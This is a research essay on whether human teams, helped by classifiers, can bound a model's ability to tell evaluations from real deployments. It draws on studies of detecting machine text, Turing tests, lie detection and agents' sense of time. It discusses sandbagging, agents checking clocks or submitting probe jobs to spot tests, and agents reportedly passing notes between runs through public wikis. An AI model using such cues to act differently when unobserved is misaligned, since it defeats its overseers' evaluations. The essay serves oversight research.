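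Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, found people who could do much better. They first gave five freelancers 60 articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o under the same headlines. Four of the freelancers did little better than chance. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect. They then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well. The last column below adds d′, calculated from the average rates.

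| | Machine-written articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who rarely or never wrote with language models | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.2 |

The two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. The heavy users had no formal training and received no feedback in the experiment, but their work had taught them in a similar way. An editor who asks a model for a draft knows the model wrote it, so each draft is a labelled example. From these examples she learns which words models overuse, while an inexperienced reader suspects any fancy word.

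Nine people are a small sample, and the two studies are not directly comparable. Clark and colleagues cut their texts off at around 100 words, whereas articles in the later study could run to almost 1,000. GPT-4o may also have a more recognisable style than GPT-3 had. Still, testing only inexperienced readers would have led a researcher to the badly mistaken conclusion that people could not tell GPT-4o's articles from journalists'.

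The experts' skill also varied with what they had seen. Russell and colleagues ran four more rounds of 60 articles with other models and with attempts to avoid detection. One expert who had never used Claude mistook 30% of human-written articles for machine-written ones in the round with Claude's articles, after making no such mistakes in the first round. Another caught at least 87% of machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer model, and none when o1-Pro's articles were also disguised as human writing.

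The five experts made different mistakes, so their majority vote was much more reliable than the individual experts and misjudged only one of the 300 articles. An experimenter who wants an upper bound should therefore measure the team's combined answers as well as the best individual's.

At the time, these experts were clearly better than a prompted model. GPT-4o, given no examples, caught 71% of the machine-written articles over the five rounds and only 7% of the disguised ones. Models have improved a great deal since. Desai and colleagues gave models from 2024 to 2026 the same 860 documents and asked whether a person or a machine had written the words, and which had supplied the ideas. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on either question.

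| Model | Year | Who wrote the words | Who supplied the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 55% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 94% | 97% |

Most of Fable 5.2's mistakes about the words were on human texts that a machine had reworked, sometimes very lightly. It correctly identified every text written entirely by a person and 96.5% of those written entirely by a machine. These rates are close to those of the experts' majority vote, although the experts judged different documents. In early 2025, it was reasonable to assume that experienced people were at least as good as models at this task, but less than two years later that assumption needed new evidence.

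### Cues that people see but do not use

Models have also become better at avoiding the signs that people look for. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) had 530 people and GPT-4 write advice to a friend with relationship trouble. Other people then rated how likely each text was to be human. With plain instructions, their average ratings separated the two sources with an AUC of 0.83. When the instructions told GPT-4 that readers would guess the source and that it should pass as human, the AUC fell to 0.62. Two further experiments found similar drops, from 0.88 to 0.63 and from 0.88 to 0.69. The human writers got the same instructions, but their texts were not rated as any more human.

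The texts were still much easier to tell apart than that. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated the average frequency of the words in each text. GPT-4 used rarer words than people did, and this measure alone separated the sources with an AUC of 0.96 under plain instructions and 0.92 when GPT-4 was instructed to pass as human. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.0, and an AUC of 0.62 to only about 0.4. Readers could see every word and were somewhat inclined to trust plain language, but they made poor use of the difference in word frequency.

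These were ordinary internet users, so the drop may not apply to people with more experience. Russell and colleagues' experts, voting together, caught all 30 of the disguised articles in their last round.

Experience seems to help much less with lie detection, where police officers hardly do better than students. One likely reason is that police officers often never learn whether a suspect was lying, whereas people who use a language model every day always know which text it wrote.

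### Adding a classifier to the team

Griffin and his co-authors accept that people would probably weigh evidence less well than a model, and they propose a remedy.

The human team explores first, leaving records of what its members did and saw. The experimenters know whether each record comes from a staged test or a staged deployment. They then add a classifier head to the language model, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a label, and fine-tune the model on the labelled records. The classifier can use whatever the model learned in pretraining, including patterns that no team member would notice. If both the team and the classifier fail to separate the two kinds of record, the team's failure is much stronger evidence than it would be alone.

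Asking the model for its opinion would be simpler, but the model might sandbag. Griffin et al. think it unlikely that an expert-level model could keep sandbagging after being fine-tuned on correct labels. The method is also safe to use on an untrusted model, because the classifier takes no actions.

The advice experiment shows why this could work. People missed the difference in vocabulary in those texts and the difference in the length of exam solutions, though both were plainly visible. A simple regression found the difference in length, and a classifier trained on the advice texts would probably have found the difference in vocabulary.

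But a trained classifier can do worse than a prompted model. Desai and colleagues compared their models with IdeaLens, a detector trained by its developers to recognise machine-generated ideas. IdeaLens classified 86% of the 860 documents correctly, while Fable 5.2 classified 97% correctly with no solved examples. An experimenter who trained a classifier on top of a weaker or older model might therefore set the bound too low. The remedy works only if the experimenter fine-tunes the model whose ability is in question, or one at least as strong.

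A classifier head also gives its answer without first working through the evidence in writing. This may not matter for writers the model knows well. Fable 5.2 named about 90% of the Reddit users it rated very familiar, however much it reasoned. For users it rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, though there were only 19 such users. A classifier head could miss evidence that the model would piece together by reasoning, so the experimenter could also fine-tune the model to reason about a record before labelling it.

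### New kinds of case

A classifier may learn a misleading rule from its examples. Suppose every staged test gives the model a chance to steal data, while the staged deployments also include chances to tamper with monitoring software. The classifier could do well by labelling anything about monitoring as a deployment. A real model could not use this rule because it would have no information about which tests its developers have built, so the classifier's results would make the tests look easier to recognise than they are.

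Griffin and his co-authors therefore want the experimenters to hold back whole kinds of evaluation from the training records and see whether the classifier still works on them. Detectors of machine-written text have often failed similar tests. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, an automatic detector called RADAR caught 67% of GPT-4o's articles and none of Claude's. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught all of GPT-4o's articles but only 47% of o1-Pro's disguised ones. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that simple classifiers predict a Reddit user's personality type, gender or country much better in some communities than in others. Trained lie detectors also lose accuracy on new material.

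A classifier may fail on a new kind of case because the new tests and deployments are impossible to tell apart, or because it learned only the signs of the old ones. Only the first reason would reassure a developer, because in the second case a model with broad pretraining might well succeed where the classifier fails. Desai and colleagues checked their strongest models on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The models had no training examples for the task, so they had not learned the quirks of any particular set of them.

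The experimenter should therefore report the results for familiar and new kinds of evaluation separately. If the classifier succeeds on familiar kinds and fails on new ones, she has not established an upper bound. She also needs enough records, although human sessions are expensive. If a classifier gets 20 out of 40 held-back sessions right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 35% to 65%, and the true range is wider if the 40 sessions come from only three or four kinds of evaluation.

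### Knowledge cut-offs

Classifiers and people can also succeed by using information that the model would not have, such as events after its knowledge cut-off, the date when its pretraining text ends. Suppose a company stopped using a software package yesterday, but the test environment still contains it. A team member who works there would see at once that something was wrong, whereas a model whose training ended months ago would have no information about the change.

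Differences like this make the human team more likely to succeed, which strengthens arguments based on its failure and weakens those based on its success. Griffin and his co-authors consider the problem minor because it only makes their upper bound more cautious. However, designers might spend time fixing faults that no model could notice.

They suggest that team members explain their reasoning to a judge, who can ask them to disregard anything the model could not know. They doubt this would fully work, because people can't unlearn what they have noticed. The reasons people give may also differ from their actual reasons. For example, people are bad at describing the cues they use to judge whether someone is lying.

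A classifier can't follow such a request. If every deployment in the records has the new version of a package and every test has the old one, the classifier will learn to tell them apart by version. Griffin and his co-authors recommend keeping the environments up to date, which removes this difference.

Another solution is to change the records and see whether the verdicts change. Desai and colleagues did something like this with dates. One of their models, Claude Opus 5.5, sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a year before language models were common. They replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026 and ran the models again. For the three strongest models they tried, at most four of the 190 verdicts on either question changed, no more than when they repeated the original prompt. The dates appeared in the explanations but had little effect on the answers. For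 a weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 30 verdicts about ideas changed. An experimenter could replace version numbers and dates in the team's records in the same way, but only if she had thought of them as possible clues.

The judge should be careful not to discount too much evidence, because a model can recognise something new by its resemblance to something old. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the source of machine-written texts. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026. For those, it usually named an older model from the same company. It named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including two models released after Opus 5.5. Suppose people had recognised the company from a new model's style. If the judge had discarded that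 evidence because the model was too recent for Opus 5.5 to know, the resulting bound would have been far too low.

The bias can reverse for models trained after the experiment. Their training text may include descriptions of the evaluation, or published records of other models taking it, none of which the people who failed had read. Unless the developers keep the evaluation private, the team's failure becomes weaker evidence with each new generation of models.

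### What the people never looked at

The classifier is given only what the team saw. If nobody opened a certain folder, its contents are not in the records, and the classifier cannot recover them however well it weighs the evidence. A model exploring for itself might have gone straight to that folder because of something odd in the first few lines of output. Griffin and his co-authors regard this as the main gap in their proposal.

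The experiments on authorship show how much can depend on the part that an observer sees, though they do not test exploration, because the model receives the whole text at once. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each of 34 new research papers.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
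| Full text | 76% |

Opus 5.5 was also asked different questions. With the keywords or the abstract, it had to name two researchers who worked on the problem, while with the full text it had to say who wrote the paper. If a human team had collected only the abstracts, a classifier trained on them would have been a poor guide to what the model could do with the full papers.

An experimenter can narrow the gap by working in rounds. After the first sessions, she trains the classifier and checks which parts of the records its outputs depend on. She then sends the team back to look for more evidence of that kind. This uses some of the model's knowledge to guide the search without letting an untrusted model act.

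The experimenter could also measure the gap on a model that is already public. The model and the human team would explore the same environments, and the experimenter would train one classifier on the model's records and another on the team's. If the classifier trained on the model's records did clearly better on new environments, the model would be finding evidence that people miss. Equal scores would be more reassuring, but only about that model, and only if it had searched for evidence of where it was.

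## Memory, repetition and the sense of time

A human team that explores one environment after another remembers the earlier ones. By the last session, its members have seen many examples, may have learned which of their answers were right, and may be tired. A language model usually starts each conversation with no record of the previous ones. An experimenter who overlooks this difference may compare people who have practised with a model that has not, or mistake the team's tiredness for a lack of skill.

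### What people learn along the way

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested how much feedback helps people recognise machine-written text. In the experiment, 254 native Czech speakers each read 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and said which they thought was by the person. One group learned the right answer after every pair, while participants in the other saw only their overall scores at the end.

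The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), and the group without it 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%). Only the group with feedback improved during the session. Its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, which took its accuracy from roughly 55% to roughly 75% over the session, although the results for individual trials varied a lot. Its average of 65% therefore understates how well these people could do by the end.

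Feedback also made people's confidence more informative. Participants without feedback were less accurate the more confident they felt, and at the highest of seven confidence levels they were right less than half the time. An experimenter looking for rare signs among confident answers should first give people feedback on practice items.

Feedback does not always help. In *Magically deceptive biological motion*, observers watched a conjuror's sleight of hand and said which hand held the coin. They saw 68 clips that revealed the answer and then a second block that did not, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. With a novice conjuror they were right 74.2% of the time, so the clips did contain usable information. (The block with feedback came first, so the comparison could miss some learning, because observers would have carried it into the second block.)

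Lie detection also seems hard to teach. In *I Told You So!*, people who knew more of the real cues to lying were modestly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies, though the experiment may have had too few well-informed participants to detect an effect. The older adults in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* got better at recognising the cues they had practised, but no better at detecting deceit.

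Members of a team can also learn from one another. *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* summarises earlier research in which groups detected deception more accurately than individuals, especially if their members had worked together before. Group size made no significant difference. To find an upper bound, it therefore makes sense to recruit colleagues, let them discuss their evidence, and continue the practice until their accuracy stops rising.

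### Fatigue

Researchers have expected people's performance to decline over long sessions since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for this decline in English breast screening, where 360 specialists examined X-ray images of more than a million women.

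The specialists detected about the same share of cancers throughout 200 cases without a long break. From the start to the 200th case, the share of women they sent for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Since most women who go for further tests turn out not to have cancer, overall accuracy rose. Easier cases at the end cannot explain this, because in half of the trial two specialists read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the pattern.

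Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the specialists' criterion shifted while their d′ stayed the same. An experimenter who runs long sessions should therefore calculate d′ separately for early and late trials. The specialists also chose their own pace and breaks and knew that a mistake could lead to someone's death, so paid participants on a fixed schedule may tire more.

### What a model carries over

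A language model's parameters do not change between conversations. The model can use what it learned in training, which may include the test material, and its context, which is the text it receives and writes in the current conversation. Some products now save information from one conversation and use it in the next.

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024. At first, the system mostly saved details that users told it to remember. Since April 2025, it has also drawn on past chats through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 version keeps a summary that users can read and correct, and updates it as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which factual recall rose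 from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, so the memory is useful but incomplete.

An experimenter who runs 200 trials through an ordinary ChatGPT account may not get 200 independent trials, because ChatGPT's memory can carry information from one chat to the next. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that users can switch memory off or open a temporary chat. Deleting earlier chats may not be enough, since OpenAI warns that memories saved from them can remain.

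Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, can also leave notes in files for later runs. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) prevented this by giving every run a new session and workspace. Internet access gives agents another way to pass information between runs. The paper cites an investigation of agents that used public wikis for this and are believed to come from internal runs at OpenAI.

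Memory may also make tests harder to disguise. A deployed assistant may have two years of notes about its user, while an assistant in a test has either no notes or invented ones. If the human team works without invented notes, its failure to recognize a test doesn't show whether a model would find such notes convincing.

### Two hundred trials, twice

Suppose an experimenter has 200 records of sessions in a computing environment, half from tests and half from deployments. She shows them one at a time to one person, who judges whether each came from a test or a deployment and then learns the answer. She also gives each record to a model in a separate conversation, with no examples and no memory of the others.

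The person learns the task while giving the 200 answers, whereas the model starts the task afresh in each of its 200 separate runs. Those runs are therefore fairly compared with the first answers of 200 different people. A fair comparison with the one person requires a model that receives every earlier record and its answer before judging the next one.

The results might look like this:

| | First 100 records | Last 100 records |
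|---|---|---|
| One person with feedback | 60% | 70% |
| Model in separate runs | 55% | 55% |
| Model with all earlier records and answers in its context | 65% | 85% |

From the first two rows alone, the experimenter would conclude that people are better than the model at this task, and that their failure on a harder version would therefore set an upper bound on the model's ability. The third row reverses that conclusion by showing that the person outperformed the model only because she had practised and it had not.

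The relevant row depends on how the model will work. If it will start every session without notes or access to earlier sessions, the separate runs are the closest match, and an argument from the person's failure is more cautious because she had practice that the model won't have. If the model will keep notes, the third row is a closer match, though that row is too generous in one respect, because nobody will tell a deployed model which of its earlier sessions were tests.

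Seeing many records can help a model identify the tests even if it isn't given the answers. If half of the records contain the same odd user name, a model that sees them all can notice that they fall into two groups, though it would still have to work out which group contains the tests. If a long series of records all comes from one source, a model that keeps them can combine weak evidence from each.

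Experiments with solved examples make it plausible, but not certain, that the third row would be much higher than the second. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, an early model with a long context, generally improved by about the same amount each time the number of examples doubled, while GPT-4o improved less steadily. More examples can also make results worse. In *AdapShot* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples but 73% with 512, and with 1,024 it ran out of computer memory. *From Few to Many* (2025) finds that a few well-chosen examples can match or beat the whole collection.

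These models are small or old, and the tasks did not test whether a model can recognise its own situation. The results still show that an experimenter should try several numbers of examples, keep the best result and confirm it on new records. Studies of lie detection have often used only a few examples. When Velutharambath and colleagues added solved examples to their prompts, they used four, two truthful and two deceptive, while a person who has judged 200 statements with feedback has had fifty times as many.

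### The passing of time

People also feel how long things take. A team member may notice that a supposed colleague answers a long question in two seconds and conclude that the colleague is a program. A model can infer how much time has passed only from its context, for example from timestamps, the number of tool calls or the amount of text.

Griffin and his co-authors consider this difference minor because, like knowledge cut-offs, it only makes their upper bound more conservative. One reader replied that a smart enough model could check the system clock, the clocks of servers or the logs of programs. A tester could falsify these, but the model might detect the falsification. The reader thought it safest to assume that a model could find out the time.

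A model with tools can easily estimate how long a user took to reply by reading the clock at the end of one turn and again at the start of the next. Results from recent experiments are mixed on whether models do this.

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six models pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to write. From the text alone, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, mainly because longer replies take longer to write. With accurate timestamps, they were right 77% to 99% of the time. When the timestamps showed that the shorter reply had taken longer, one small model fell to 27%, while two reasoning models stayed at 98% or above.

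Models are worse at using the time when nobody asks about it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models conversations that contained information from an earlier search. The models had to choose between answering from that information and searching again, and the researchers compared their choices with those of human raters. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. The Qwen3 models referred to a specific timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. Further training on similar conversations greatly improved the models that received it, so the low scores reflect default behavior rather than a limit on what the models could learn.

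Models estimate elapsed time badly when they have no record of it. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long they had taken on tasks they had just finished. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, but it estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the two situations separately on much newer agents, from 2026. They took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its run had lasted. With the normal record available, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other signs of time from the record, along with the model's hidden reasoning, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rose to about 2.6. With an error of 2.6, an agent might estimate that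 a ten-minute run took four minutes or 26. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short question-and-answer tasks. Without those tasks, Sol's error was 1.7 and Astra's was 1.4.

These results support the reader's reply for agents that work in a normal computing environment. Every record that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained clues about time, and many agents searched their own records for clock readings. Some agents may look for such information unprompted. The investigation that found the shared wikis also reported agents using an outside signal to try to find out when their runs would end.

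But a model that can check the time still does not sense it passing. On two hard questions, Fable 5.1 was told to work for 75 seconds but started counting only when it first checked the clock. In one of these runs, it had already been thinking for ten minutes by then. A person would have noticed without a clock that much more than 75 seconds had passed. A model could also miss a suspicious delay if it had no reason to check the time before and after it.

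The difference is therefore smaller than the proposal suggests, but it still favours people. If people succeed, the experimenter needs to know whether they relied on delays the model would not have detected.

### Taking back what people noticed

Griffin and his co-authors suggest two ways to remove this advantage, besides setting a minimum response time for tools. In the first, the classifier decides from a written transcript of the session that leaves out the team's impressions of time. An experimenter could do the same with people by having one group explore and another group, which never felt the delays, decide from the transcripts.

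The transcript has to contain the same information about time that the model would see. If the experimenter removes every timestamp, she may take away evidence that a real agent would use, which would make the upper bound too low. If she leaves in the times at which team members typed their notes, the readers get evidence that the model would lack. Some information about time will probably remain even without timestamps. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the correlation between the number of visible events in a record and the length of the run was 0.91 for agents in one program and 0.52 in another. The explorers' behaviour can also reveal timing. An explorer who finds a reply suspiciously quick may start asking that user trick questions, which will appear in the transcript.

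The second remedy is a judge's instruction to disregard something, and an example shows why people cannot fully comply. Suppose a team member starts out undecided, and a quick reply makes a test seem three times as likely as a deployment. She then finds an oddly named file. On its own, the file would favour a test by only 1.2 to 1, but because she is already suspicious, she takes it to favour a test by 2 to 1. Her odds in favour of a test are now 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

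The judge tells her to ignore the quick reply, so she divides her odds by three and gets 2 to 1, or 67%. Somebody who had never noticed the reply would be at 1.2 to 1, or 55%. She has followed the instruction correctly, but the reply still affects her answer because it changed how she read the file. She may also have opened that folder only because the reply made her suspicious, in which case a person without that clue would not have found the file.

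Milička and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence that people find it hard to give up a misleading clue. Without feedback, participants' odds of being right were nearly eight times higher when they found the human text easier to read, which suggests that they took readability as a sign of human writing. With feedback after every pair, the odds were still more than three times higher. Part of this remaining difference may come from early trials, before the feedback had much effect.

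An experimenter can change the environment instead of relying on people to forget. One group could take part in sessions with natural delays, and another in sessions where simulated and real users take equally long to reply. If people recognise tests only when the delays differ, they needed timing to do so. Whether their success counts against the evaluation then depends on whether the deployed model will have a clock.

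## Tools, questioning and outside help

People who decide from a transcript can use only the evidence someone else collected. Most participants in the experiments so far had the same limitation, since they read exam problems, watched recordings or sorted articles and could not ask for more information. An agent in a real computing environment can also gather evidence itself by opening files, running commands and asking its users questions.

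Suppose, for example, that someone wants to know which of the two offices that send out letters she is dealing with, and she may write to it with one question.

| Question | Replies | TV | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When are you open? | Identical | 0 | 50% |
| Will my parcel arrive tomorrow? | "Yes" from A 60% of the time and from B 40% | 0.20 | 60% |
| What is your street address? | Never the same | 1 | 100% |

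A person who receives only the replies about opening hours can do no better than guess, however skilled she is, but someone who chooses the question can be right every time. People who fail with fixed material might therefore still succeed if they could gather their own. If they succeed with fixed material, a questioner could succeed too, because she could ask the questions that produced it and get the same evidence.

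> best accuracy with a free choice of one question = (1 + the largest TV that any question produces) / 2

If she may ask several questions and choose each in the light of earlier replies, the limit can only rise.

### Judges who ask and judges who read

The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is a discrimination task in which the judge can ask questions. The judge holds a conversation by text and then says whether the other party, the "witness", is a person or a machine. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) separated the asking from the judging by giving 500 transcripts of earlier tests, half of them with human witnesses, to 109 students and two language models to judge. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) repeated the comparison with 616 new conversations and 50 new readers.

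| Who judged | Accuracy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who questioned the witness | 64.8% | 64% |
| People who read the transcript | 48.6% | 60% |
| Models that read the transcript | GPT-4: 36.4%; GPT-3.5: 31.4% | GPT-4o: 49% |

In the first experiment, questioners did 16 points better than readers. But the questioners were recruited through social media and the readers were psychology students, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the replication, both groups came from the same pool of students and took part at about the same time. The gap shrank to four points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

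Questions may be worth more than four points, because the readers also saw every question and answer. They couldn't choose the questions or see the reply times, which the experimenters had disguised anyway by delaying the models' messages in proportion to their length. Students could use the answers to another student's questions almost as well as the student who asked them. This comparison doesn't show how much more the judges could have learned from better questions, and Rathi and colleagues suggest that the judges may not have known which questions were most telling.

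GPT-3.5 scored so far below 50% in the first experiment that it evidently told people and machines apart but swapped the labels. With every verdict reversed, it would have been right 68.6% of the time, more often than the people who had asked the questions. The transcripts therefore contained more information than the human readers used.

In an earlier test, judges who talked to one witness at a time took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*). In the latest experiments, judges talked to a person and a machine at once and picked the human (Jones and Bergen, 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*). A side-by-side choice should be easier. For example, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would be right on 69% of single items and 76% of pairs.

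The judges still did badly. The table gives the share of tests in which they picked the machine as the human, as reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). The 284 participants in the five-minute version were students and paid volunteers, and another 205 volunteers took part in the longer one. The three language models were instructed to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture. ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

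| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

Tripling the time made no difference for LLaMa, the only language model in both columns. The judges mostly made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, which the persona had prepared the models for. Without the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. Students did slightly better than the online volunteers. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* says this may be because the students could ask about shared experiences and life on campus.

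Judges who pick GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time can tell it apart from people, but they misread the difference. The test also used ordinary participants, and Dolan lists specialists and trained judges among the topics for future research. So although the judges could ask anything and still failed, their failure doesn't set a limit on what good questions could reveal.

### Questions that produce the evidence

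Research on lies shows more clearly what good questions can do. Jarrett's *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (2014) summarises Timothy Levine's complaint that nearly all earlier studies had people watch passively for signs of lying. Real interrogators ask strategic questions. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues therefore had experts interview people who might have cheated in a trivia game, then showed the tapes to non-experts. ScienceBlog, a science news site, gives the results of the second experiment.

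| Interviewer | Interviews the interviewer judged correctly | Accuracy of non-experts who watched the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 33 of 33 (100%) | 79.1% (136 students) |
| Five US federal agents | 87 of 89 (97.8%) | 93.6% |

Passive judges usually get about 54% right. Allowing for sampling error, the expert's true accuracy for interviews of this kind was probably at least 89%, and the agents' at least 92%. The last column is more revealing because it shows that people with no special skill scored 25 to 40 points above the usual figure just by watching interviews in which someone had asked the right questions. As in the Turing test, the questioner had only a modest advantage over the onlookers.

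Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015) disputed these findings in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*. According to Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, the critics attributed the results to a task so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair reply that high accuracy is possible when what people say is informative in context and the interrogator can encourage honest confessions, and that these conditions are common outside the laboratory.

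The critics have a point about expertise, since the evidence comes from only six interviewers and one kind of lie, and the watchers' high scores suggest that judging was easy by the end of an interview. Untrained people would have to interview the same kind of suspects to show whether the experts' skill mattered. *Active Deception Detection* reports that merely interacting with a speaker or asking questions produces results similar to passive watching, which is a reason to think the skill did matter. An interviewer who presses for confessions may also get false ones, the danger the critics put in their title, and outside an experiment she has no record of who really cheated.

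Who is right about expertise matters little for inferences about models. If a task becomes easy once somebody asks the right question, the 54% that passive judges score does not measure its difficulty. An agent in a computing environment can also probe for an answer. For example, it can submit a job to the cluster and check whether the result fits the data it sent. An invented result shows the agent that it is in a test.

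### Matching tools, time and attempts

To get an upper bound, researchers should give people every means of gathering evidence that the model will have. To get a lower bound, they should give the model every means the people had.

A person with a search engine can look a fact up instead of judging how plausible it sounds. Staab and colleagues' labellers had this advantage over the models. When a model will have web access, people tested without it face a harder task, and their failure proves little. Search can also turn up published descriptions of the test itself.

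An agent that can run code could compute the counts and ratios in Golub and colleagues' regression in seconds, but without labelled examples it would still have to work out what they mean. People who judge by eye need at least a spreadsheet to compete.

A model reads far faster than a person, so giving both the same number of minutes does not give them the same opportunity. To find an upper bound on people's scores, the experimenter can extend the time limit until the scores stop rising. The LLaMa result suggests that five minutes was already enough for small talk, but it doesn't show whether five minutes was enough for a systematic interrogation.

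How extra attempts help depends on whether the participant can recognise a right answer. Suppose an observer choosing between two labels is right 60% of the time. Taking the majority vote of five independent judgments of the same item raises this to 68%. Giving credit if any of the five is right raises it to 99%, but somebody tossing a coin would score 97%. Giving credit for any right answer suits tasks such as hacking, where a success is obvious, but is worthless for a choice between two labels.

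An agent looking for a giveaway has the easier task, because it needs only one decisive find. If each session has a 10% chance of producing one, ten sessions have a 65% chance. A reader of the human-team proposal took this further, objecting that a model that needs to misbehave only once could wait for the most convincing deployment out of perhaps a billion. A human team cannot examine that many. If it examined 300 staged deployments and found none that was unmistakable, up to 1% of such deployments could still be unmistakable, which would be ten million out of a billion.

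The human baseline in *Judging the Judges* shows how much a comparison can depend on such details. The d′ values follow from the published rates, with "machine" as the signal.

| | Students who questioned | Students who read | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Up to five minutes of their own questions | Finished transcript | Finished transcript |
| Reply times visible | Yes | No | No |
| Conversations per judge | Five or six on average | 50 in a row | One per fresh session |
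| Machines recognised | 60% | 53% | 25% |
| People recognised | 71% | 73% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 60% | 49% |
| d′ | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o's d′ is about the same as the readers', so the rates don't support Rathi and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. Its d′ could be off by nearly 0.3 in either direction, because it rests on only about 18 people whom GPT-4o mistook for machines. GPT-4o's accuracy was low because it took 81% of the witnesses for people. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because machines took part in 395 of the 616 conversations, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 64%, the same as the students who asked the questions.

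The student readers and GPT-4o had the same transcripts and instructions, but only the students could learn from one conversation to the next. This probably put GPT-4o at only a slight disadvantage, since the students did not improve during the session, though the readers in the 2024 experiment did improve slightly. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the students, because about four of them read each transcript and the table gives their average rather than their combined verdict. Overall, it is a reasonably fair comparison of how well they judged transcripts, but it does not show how well GPT-4o would have done as a questioner.

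### People with a model's advice

In the human-team proposal, people get help from language models. If the members knew which answer to trust, the team would have at least the abilities of both, because they could adopt the model's answer whenever it was better than their own. Experiments measure what people with advice actually do, which can fall short of this when they trust the wrong answer.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged ten written accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. A slider beside each account showed the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The experimenters generated the detector's verdicts to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told participants the detector's accuracy.

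| Stated accuracy of the AI | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The people with the better detector would have scored 0.90 if they had copied its answers. Their corrections instead lowered sensitivity (d′) from about 1.8 to 1.0 under the bell-curve model. The people with the weaker detector showed no statistically significant improvement over the detector alone.

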